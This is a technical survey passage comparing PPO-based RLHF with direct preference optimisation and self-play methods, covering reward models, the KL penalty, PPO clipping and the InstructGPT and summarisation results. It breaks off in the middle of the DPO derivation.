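# PPO-based RLHF compared with direct, game-theoretic and self-play preference methods

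## Learning from pairwise comparisons: the basic parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does, instead of a hand-written measure of success. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, people usually judge by comparison, reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. The standard method first trains a network to score responses, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. It then adjusts the language model by trial and error until it produces high-scoring text. This second step usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

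Two groups of alternatives omit parts of PPO-based RLHF. Direct methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate scoring network. Game-theoretic methods look for a language model whose responses no other model can beat on average, usually by comparing the model's own responses with one another.

The term "RLHF" is used loosely. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace it to an older field, preference-based reinforcement learning, and point out that a 2017 paper often cited as the start of RLHF used the older term. "RLHF" usually means a learned scoring network plus reinforcement learning, but the survey applies it more widely, and in many experiments the feedback comes from another AI model instead of people. So when a paper reports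 beating RLHF, the baseline could be any of several different setups.

### Policies and comparison data

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in y. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training process in these terms.

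During pretraining, the policy learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. For supervised fine-tuning, developers then collect prompts with good responses, typically written by people, and train the policy to give those responses a higher probability. The policy learns to imitate the responses, but this training provides no information about which of two acceptable answers is better. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned policy usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, and later training penalises the policy for moving away from it.

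Each entry in a comparison dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a draft that apologises and promises a new date, and the rejected one is advice to say you were busy. The entry records which response won, but not by how much. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Their comparisons are now distributed as the HH-RLHF dataset.

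People also often disagree with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, when judging summaries, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found agreement of only about 63% between their own researchers and their crowdworkers. Because disagreement is this common, it makes sense to treat a preference as a probability.

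### Reward models and preference models

The usual source of that probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's score plus a random error, and picks the response whose perceived score is higher. They also assume that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

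Since only differences between scores count, adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't change the best policy either, and DPO relies on this. Bradley–Terry still assumes much more than that preferences form a consistent order. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The model then requires about 77.8% to prefer A to C, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. If the figure were 65%, the population would still rank the three responses consistently, but Bradley–Terry could not fit its preferences exactly.

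A reward model is a network that estimates the scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised fine-tuned model by adding one new output layer that returns a single number. Training then minimises

L(r) = −E log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where E stands for the average over the dataset. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people actually made. A pair whose winner is ahead by 1 adds 0.31; a pair whose winner is behind by 1 adds 1.31, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

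Scores fitted this way can give decent probabilities. Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with how often the higher-scored response won. For networks trained on helpfulness data, the win rates were close to the Bradley–Terry curve. Networks trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. However, calibration is averaged over many pairs, so errors on particular pairs can cancel out.

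A preference model takes both responses at once and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train one by ordinary classification on the labels, and suggest starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. The only constraint is that the probabilities for the two orders sum to one, so if y beats y′ with probability 0.6, y′ beats y with probability 0.4. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lays the probabilities out as a table with a row and a column for every response. A reward model compresses this table. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 different pairs, and Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all 45 probabilities from nine free numbers (ten scores, minus one because adding the same constant to every score changes nothing). Unlike a set of scores, a preference model can also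 represent a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

Whether a reward model or a pairwise network predicts preferences better depends on the data. Zhang and Ranganath trained both on labels from a judge model that stood in for people. On the OpenAssistant dataset, where the original annotators had ranked all the responses in one order, the reward model was right on 82.8% of pairs and the pairwise network on 80.5%. On HH-RLHF, which imposes no such ranking, the reward model was right on 81.4% and the pairwise network on 85.2%. Munos and colleagues add that a reward model's scores depend on which responses people happened to compare, while a preference model's outputs essentially don't. This is a problem only when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, because when it holds, any broad sample with enough data gives the same score differences.

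The term "preference model" can be misleading. Bai and colleagues use it for their scoring network, which is a reward model because it assigns a score to a single response.

### Reward with a KL penalty

Simply maximising the average score would be risky, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference model:

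maximise E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E averages over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its output close to what the reward model was trained on.

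This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, so under Bradley–Terry 73% of people prefer B. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × exp(1) ≈ 0.544. Dividing B's weight by the sum of the two gives B a probability of about 40%. The best policy under this penalty therefore produces A more often than B, although most people prefer B. B's probability rises to 65% at β = 0.5 and to 99.98% at β = 0.1.

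At β = 1, the objective is 0.20 for a policy that stays at the reference model. Always answering B earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The 40% mixture gives about 0.30, the highest value of any mixture. The policy's mixture depends on the reference model, the score gap and β, and nothing in the formula makes it match the 73% split of opinion among people.

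Z(x) sums over every possible response, which is too many to compute for real text. PPO works towards the optimum by sampling responses and using them to improve the policy. DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels when it compares two responses to the same prompt. In theory, both methods have the same optimal policy.

### Signal, data and optimiser

Disputes over "RLHF versus DPO" or "RLHF versus self-play" often conflate the choices of signal, data and optimiser, which a designer can make separately. The signal can be a score from a reward model or a win rate, which is how often a response beats others according to a preference model. The data can be a fixed set collected beforehand (offline) or responses sampled from the current policy during training (on-policy). The optimiser can be a policy gradient method such as PPO, which samples responses and makes the well-rewarded ones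 more probable. It can also use a contrastive loss, which widens the gap between a winning and a losing response, or a regression loss, which fits that gap to a target number.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use a slightly different scheme, with axes for the preference model, the regularisation and the data. The optimiser deserves an axis too, for reasons that come out below. The usual settings are these:

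| Method | Signal | Data | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Score from a reward model | Fresh samples from the policy | Policy gradient |
| DPO | Winner and loser labels, interpreted through Bradley–Terry | Fixed set of pairs | Contrastive loss |
| Iterative DPO | Winner and loser labels from people, a reward model or a judge model | New pairs from the current policy each round | Contrastive loss |
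| Self-play preference methods | Win rate against responses from the policy itself or its earlier versions | Usually fresh samples | Policy gradient, or a contrastive or regression loss |

Self-play methods aim for a Nash policy, one that wins at least half the time against every other policy, and they can do this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several responses from one policy, compare them in pairs, and reward each response according to the share of the others it beats. Munos and colleagues note that identity preference optimisation, a regression-based relative of DPO, also becomes a form of self-play once it trains on fresh samples.

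PPO can likewise maximise a win rate. Zhang and Ranganath ran it on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, drawing one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, and using the probability that the current policy's response wins as the reward. On HH-RLHF, the best such run with a learned pairwise network beat the starting model 69.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best run with a conventional reward model. On OpenAssistant, the figures were 64.9% and 66.7%. Across all their variants, no signal was consistently better, and how well a run minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of signal or β did. This is good evidence that the optimiser can matter more than the objective, although the model was small and the same judge labelled the data and graded the results. The opponent also stayed fixed, so the experiment tests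 the signal and provides little evidence about self-play.

A reward model can also create training pairs for DPO by scoring two sampled responses and labeling the higher-scoring one the winner. A study that trains DPO on such pairs still uses a reward model, but to label the pairs rather than to supply rewards for PPO.

Data can matter just as much. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a test that trained the same base model with DPO on different sets of comparison pairs. From a starting score of 8.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, one established set added 3.0 percentage points, while pairs chosen another way added 31.6. But those pairs were much worse for training a reward model, adding 10.0 points on a separate test of reward models, compared with 29.5 for the established set. Training PPO's reward model and DPO on the same dataset may therefore not be a fair comparison, because the dataset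 may suit one of them much better.

### The recurring test beds

Most of the language-model experiments draw on a few public datasets and one benchmark.

- TL;DR is a summarisation task built from Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries by the original posters, and released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries.
- HH-RLHF holds crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot responses. Bai and colleagues describe about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness conversations the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.
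- UltraFeedback replaces people with GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions, collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pairs come afterwards: in the version that *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the top-scoring response becomes the winner and a random one of the other three the loser, which yields about 61,000 training pairs. With one pair per prompt, taken from scores, this version cannot contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt.
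- AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also judges how often a model's answers beat them.

AlpacaEval's judge is known to favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. After that correction, the same two prompts moved the baseline only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction removes the length bias,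 but a policy trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0 still gets both its training labels and its grades from GPT-4 models.

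## How PPO-based training on human feedback works, and the case for it

PPO works towards the best policy under the KL penalty by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens that led to better-than-expected results a little more probable.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where a program supplies the reward, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Two later OpenAI papers set the pattern for language models. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarisers, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train the InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When PPO is applied to text, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a_t is the next token, and an episode is one complete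 response.

### Sampling, scoring and the KL charge

A training step begins with a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT), and the policy generates a response to each. Labellers don't write or compare responses at this stage, so the prompts can be ones they have never seen.

The reward model then scores each finished response. It outputs a number at every token, but training fits only the last one to human choices. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilds the summarisation system from scratch, therefore takes the score only at the token that marks the end of the text. In an example from its smallest reward model, nearly all the earlier outputs shown lie between −1.8 and −7, while the final one is 0.65.

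Only score differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0. A summary that scores 1.3 should then have about a 79% chance of being preferred to a human-written summary that scores 0.

The KL penalty enters token by token. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

and the final token also receives the reward model's score. Over a whole response, these small charges add up to β times its log ratio, as the objective requires. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the policy gives it 0.13. The log ratio is 0.26, and at β = 0.02, the InstructGPT setting, the charge is about 0.005. A token that the policy makes less probable than the reference model does earns a small credit instead, but the average total over many samples is never a credit.

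A small KL penalty lets the policy move far from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, and their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 14 from the reference model. For a 40-token summary, that is 0.35 per token, so a typical token was about 1.4 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference model. The total penalty was about 0.7 points of reward.

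Early implementations often adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence. Most modern ones keep it fixed, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Crediting individual tokens

The reward model scores only the complete response, so the score doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) lists this sparse feedback and the very large number of possible actions as reasons why training a language model this way is harder than the usual reinforcement learning problems.

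PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which change the network's weights θ in the direction

ĝ = Ê_t [ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) · Â_t ]

Here Ê_t is the average over the tokens in the batch. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction that makes token a_t more probable in its context. Â_t is an estimate of the token's advantage, which is the total reward expected after choosing the token minus the total expected before. The update makes tokens with a positive estimated advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

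Subtracting the expected reward reduces noise in the update. Suppose every response to a prompt earns between 5 and 6. An update using raw rewards would try to make every sampled response more likely, and the useful signal would be only the small differences in how strongly it did so. If we subtract an expected reward of 5.5, the update makes a response that earns 5 less likely and one that earns 6 more likely. Both versions give the same average direction over enough samples, but the second needs far fewer samples to find it.

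The expected reward comes from the critic, a network V that reads a partial response and predicts the reward still to come. PPO usually combines the critic's predictions with the observed rewards through the generalised advantage estimate, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

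δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Each δ_t is the critic's prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the rewards that actually followed rather than on the critic's next prediction.

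Take a three-token response. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.9 before the third. The response then earns a net reward of 1.3 at the end, with the KL charges lumped in to keep the arithmetic short. Nothing follows the last token, so the prediction after it is zero. The three surprises are

- δ₁ = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2
- δ₂ = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2
- δ₃ = 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4

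With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, working backwards gives

- Â₃ = 0.4
- Â₂ = 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.58
- Â₁ = 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.58 ≈ 0.75

All three tokens become more probable. The first gets the most credit because the critic's predicted reward was lowest at that point and every later step turned out better than predicted. If the same response had earned only 0.3, the advantages would have been about −0.15, −0.37 and −0.60. The last token would have received the largest penalty because the critic had predicted a high reward until then.

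At λ = 1, the advantages in the original example would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which is the final reward minus each prediction. This estimate is right on average however bad the critic is, but it is noisy because each token's credit depends on everything sampled after it. At λ = 0, the advantages would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. These are less noisy, but any error in the critic directly affects the policy update. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, close to the setting that relies less on the critic.

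A good critic therefore helps, but there is more than one way to initialize it. In both OpenAI papers, the critic started with the reward model's weights. Others start from the supervised model with a new output layer. Copying the reward model is appealing because it is already trained to score finished responses, but results from Huang and colleagues suggest a drawback. If a reward model returns −5 halfway through a response that ends at 0.65, a critic copied from it will start out greatly underestimating the value of partial responses, and early training has to correct that.

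### Several clipped updates from one batch

Sampling is the slow part of this process. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) timed a memory-saving version of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Running the networks took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds spent on each sample, and updating the weights took 1.5. Using each batch for only one update would therefore be wasteful.

The trouble is that the policy changes after the first update, so the samples no longer come from it. Schulman and colleagues report that taking repeated steps with the plain policy gradient on the same data often changes the policy destructively. Their remedy compares the current policy with the one that wrote the samples, π_old:

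ρ_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

L = Ê_t [ min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

The clip function limits ρ_t to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 to 1.2 with the usual ε = 0.2. Training maximises L.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised this to 0.13. The ratio is now 1.3, which is outside the range. What happens next depends on the sign of the advantage, so the table shows advantages of +1 and −1, both for this case and for one in which the probability has fallen to 0.07.

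| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Gradient lowers the probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Gradient raises the probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |

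In the first row, the token was good and its probability has already risen by 30%. The smaller term is the constant 1.2, which doesn't change with the weights, so the token contributes no gradient. In the second row, the token was bad, yet its probability has risen anyway, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same weights. The smaller term is the unclipped one, so the token still contributes a gradient, which pushes its probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the policy further in a direction it has already moved far enough, but still allows corrections.

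Clipping doesn't guarantee that ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2. A single large step can overshoot, and a token's probability can change even when its own gradient is zero, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1. To keep those starting ratios at 1, Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a common training technique that disables random parts of a network. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token slightly different probabilities each time, so the ratios differ from 1 before any update.

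Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping limits change from the policy that generated the current batch, and PPO replaces that policy every round, while the KL penalty discourages distance from a fixed reference model. Without the KL penalty, a policy could stay within the clipping range in each of InstructGPT's about 500 training rounds and still end up very far from where it started.

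Each step ends by refitting the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In the three-token example, the reward to come was 1.3 at every position, so all three predictions were too low and training raises them. The updated policy then generates a new batch.

PPO implementations differ in how many times they train on each batch of responses. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and made one pass through them, while Stiennon and colleagues made four passes through each batch. Both count as standard PPO, although clipping affects the updates much more with four passes.

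The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. That average was negative because of very poor results on one task. Versions that replaced clipping with a penalty on the size of each update scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Limiting the updates was therefore essential on these tasks, and clipping worked moderately better than a penalty. However, the policies were tiny networks controlling joints, so the result doesn't settle how much clipping matters for a large pretrained language model.

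### Four networks in memory

A standard PPO run uses four networks at once.

| Network | Job | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? | Size for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses | Supervised fine-tuned model | Yes | 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL charge | Supervised fine-tuned model | No | 175 billion |
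| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Supervised fine-tuned model with a new output layer | No | 6 billion |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Reward model | Yes | 6 billion |

Santacroce and colleagues say PPO uses more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimate that PPO needs about 220 gigabytes to update all the weights of the policy and critic. Each of the processors they used had 80 gigabytes. They extrapolated the 220-gigabyte figure because they judged the full run too expensive.

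Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cut the total memory to 68 gigabytes by freezing a network's original weights and training a small set of added ones. Switching the added weights off turns the policy back into the reference model, so there is no need to store a separate copy. Santacroce and colleagues extend this approach in Hydra-PPO, which uses a single base network for all four roles and changes only what is attached to it. Hydra-PPO fits four samples at a time into about the same memory and takes 6.5 seconds per sample instead of 18.8.

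Too much sharing between the policy and critic can hurt performance. When both used the same set of added weights, the resulting model beat the others in the study 46.5% of the time on average, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 55.5% for the version with separate sets. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between full-sized policy and critic networks led to lower reward. They kept the two separate so that early critic updates wouldn't damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

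The same experiments show that two versions of PPO can perform quite differently. With the 7-billion-parameter model, plain LoRA-PPO averaged 50.7%, barely ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 48.6%, while Hydra-PPO reached 55.5%. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the order of the two PPO versions reversed. Hydra-PPO also started from a different supervised model and a different reward model, so memory-saving techniques alone don't explain the gap. But a researcher could reasonably have chosen either version as a PPO baseline and formed a quite different impression of PPO as a result.

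### The case for PPO

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with the textbook, attributes PPO's early dominance to the fact that it can use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. It also says that PPO requires a lot of computation. Supporters think this computation provides a benefit that training on a fixed set of comparisons can't.

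A reward model extends a limited number of human judgements to many more outputs. Sun describes it as a cheap stand-in for expensive human feedback. In the summarisation project, a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons scored a million summaries in each main PPO run. PPO also needed no human-written answers to its prompts, so it could draw on 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as supervised training, which could use only posts that had a suitable summary. InstructGPT's PPO stage likewise used about 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts.

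This helps only if the scores remain accurate on new material, and the early evidence was fairly encouraging. The larger summarisation reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of choices by other labellers.

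The reward model also had a systematic bias towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a reward model will tend to learn the same bias, and hard enough optimisation can lower true quality.

Supporters also argue that PPO corrects the policy's own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to continue good text. When the policy generates text on its own, it eventually produces a poor token, and the training data contains little about how to recover, so one mistake makes the next more likely. If each token carried an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a 48-token summary would contain at least one 38% of the time, and a 500-token answer more than 99% of the time. Sun argues that RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning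 because it reduces these compounding errors. PPO trains on text the policy wrote, including its mistakes, and lowers the probability of choices that led to a bad result. Stiennon and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest for long outputs.

They also objected that imitation treats all departures from the example text alike. The supervised loss can penalize an invented fact and a change of synonym equally, although only the invented fact matters to a reader. A reward model can score the two differently. Imitation also makes the policy copy poor examples along with good ones.

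These are strong arguments against relying on imitation alone, but weaker arguments for PPO over its current rivals. DPO also learns from rejected responses, and its iterative version trains on text that the current policy wrote. The arguments support combining on-policy data with some signal of quality, and PPO is one way to do that. Sun does credit PPO itself with stability, due to its nearly on-policy data and cautious updates, but compares it with off-policy reinforcement learning methods that learn the value of each action, not with DPO.

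The other attraction is that the same training loop works with many kinds of reward, because neither the advantage estimate nor the clipped objective depends on where r_t comes from. A developer can use a reward model for tone and helpfulness, then replace it with a program that checks an arithmetic answer or runs tests on code, or add the two rewards together. PPO's history makes this plausible, since its first successes all used programmed rewards, though even there it wasn't the best on every measure. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30, but an older method called ACER had the best final performance in 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

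A direct method can also use a checker by pairing a response that passes with one that fails, but it needs both for the same prompt. PPO can use a prompt even when every sampled response fails, because the critic may have predicted a higher reward than they received. A programmed reward still has to measure the right thing. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a learned reward model.

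### The summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether training on human comparisons produces better summaries than training on human examples. They fine-tuned models on the TL;DR summaries, then collected comparisons in large batches, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, and ran PPO against it. The compared summaries came from many sources, including earlier PPO policies. In the main test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the original poster's.

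Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy was about 70%, but this policy also wrote longer summaries, which labellers tend to like. Adjusting for length lowered its figure to about 65%, and length explained roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top grade to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the original posters.

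The policy also did well on news articles, which were not in its fine-tuning data, averaging 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size that had only imitated Reddit summaries averaged 4.41, and one trained on news summaries averaged 5.4. T5, a Google model also trained on news, averaged 5.92, but its summaries were almost twice as long.

The finding that the model's summaries were better than the human ones is less impressive than it sounds, because the human ones were a line or two that Reddit users wrote quickly about their own posts. The supervised baseline was also at a disadvantage. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and a fair baseline would have been trained to imitate excellent summaries that people had spent the same number of hours writing. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to build one, so their result leaves open how much of the gain came from the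 form of the feedback and how much from its quantity and care.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the overall pattern with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds. Larger models again gave better summaries after PPO, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This time GPT-3.5 judged the summaries. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, some as small as which token marks the end of a summary. Confusing that token with the one used to pad short texts can produce a model that never learns to stop writing.

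### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the recipe from one narrow task to the various tasks customers gave GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. PPO training then used the unlabelled customer prompts.

Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt 71% of the time, and to the supervised fine-tuned model 73.4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.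 On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and they were also similar when the judges were contractors who had produced none of the training data.

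Plain PPO lowered the largest model's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, from 64.3 to 43.7. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 59.9, by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates. In tests on the smallest model, even raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 100 times its normal value didn't restore the lost scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. InstructGPT refers to the version with the pretraining mixture, so a later PPO baseline that leaves it out isn't quite the InstructGPT recipe, although the mixture made little difference to labellers' preferences.

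Fine-tuning took little compute compared with pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. PPO with the pretraining mixture took 60, about twelve times as much, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A company that has already paid for pretraining can easily justify another 1.6%, but for a university group that starts from a free pretrained model, the relevant comparison is the twelvefold increase over supervised fine-tuning.

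Neither study tested PPO against another way of training on the same comparisons. The DPO paper didn't appear until 2023, and the baselines were untrained or prompted models, supervised models and human writers. The closest test was a side experiment by Stiennon and colleagues with best-of-N sampling, which uses no reinforcement learning. It draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward. This suggests that much of the improvement in the founding results came from the reward model. PPO was more practical because a PPO-trained policy writes only one summary per request, whereas best-of-512 has to write 512.

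## The case for optimising preferences directly, without a reward model

PPO needs a reward model to score the responses it samples. DPO doesn't, because one can recover the rewards that produced the best policy under the KL penalty by comparing that policy with the reference model. A developer can therefore fit the policy to human comparisons the way they would normally fit a reward model.

The idea was welcome when Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, and that most "aligned" open models had received only supervised fine-tuning.

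### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the earlier example with two responses, the best policy at β = 1 lowered A's probability from 0.8 to 0.595 and raised B's from 0.2 to 0.405. The log ratios are −0.295 for A and 0.705 for B, and log Z is 0.295. Adding log Z to each ratio recovers the original scores of 0 and 1.

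Nobody can compute the normaliser Z(x) for real text, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β log Z(x). Substituting the formula into Bradley–Terry therefore cancels it:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

DPO then replaces the unknown π_opt with the policy in training, π_θ, and maximises the probability of the choices people made:

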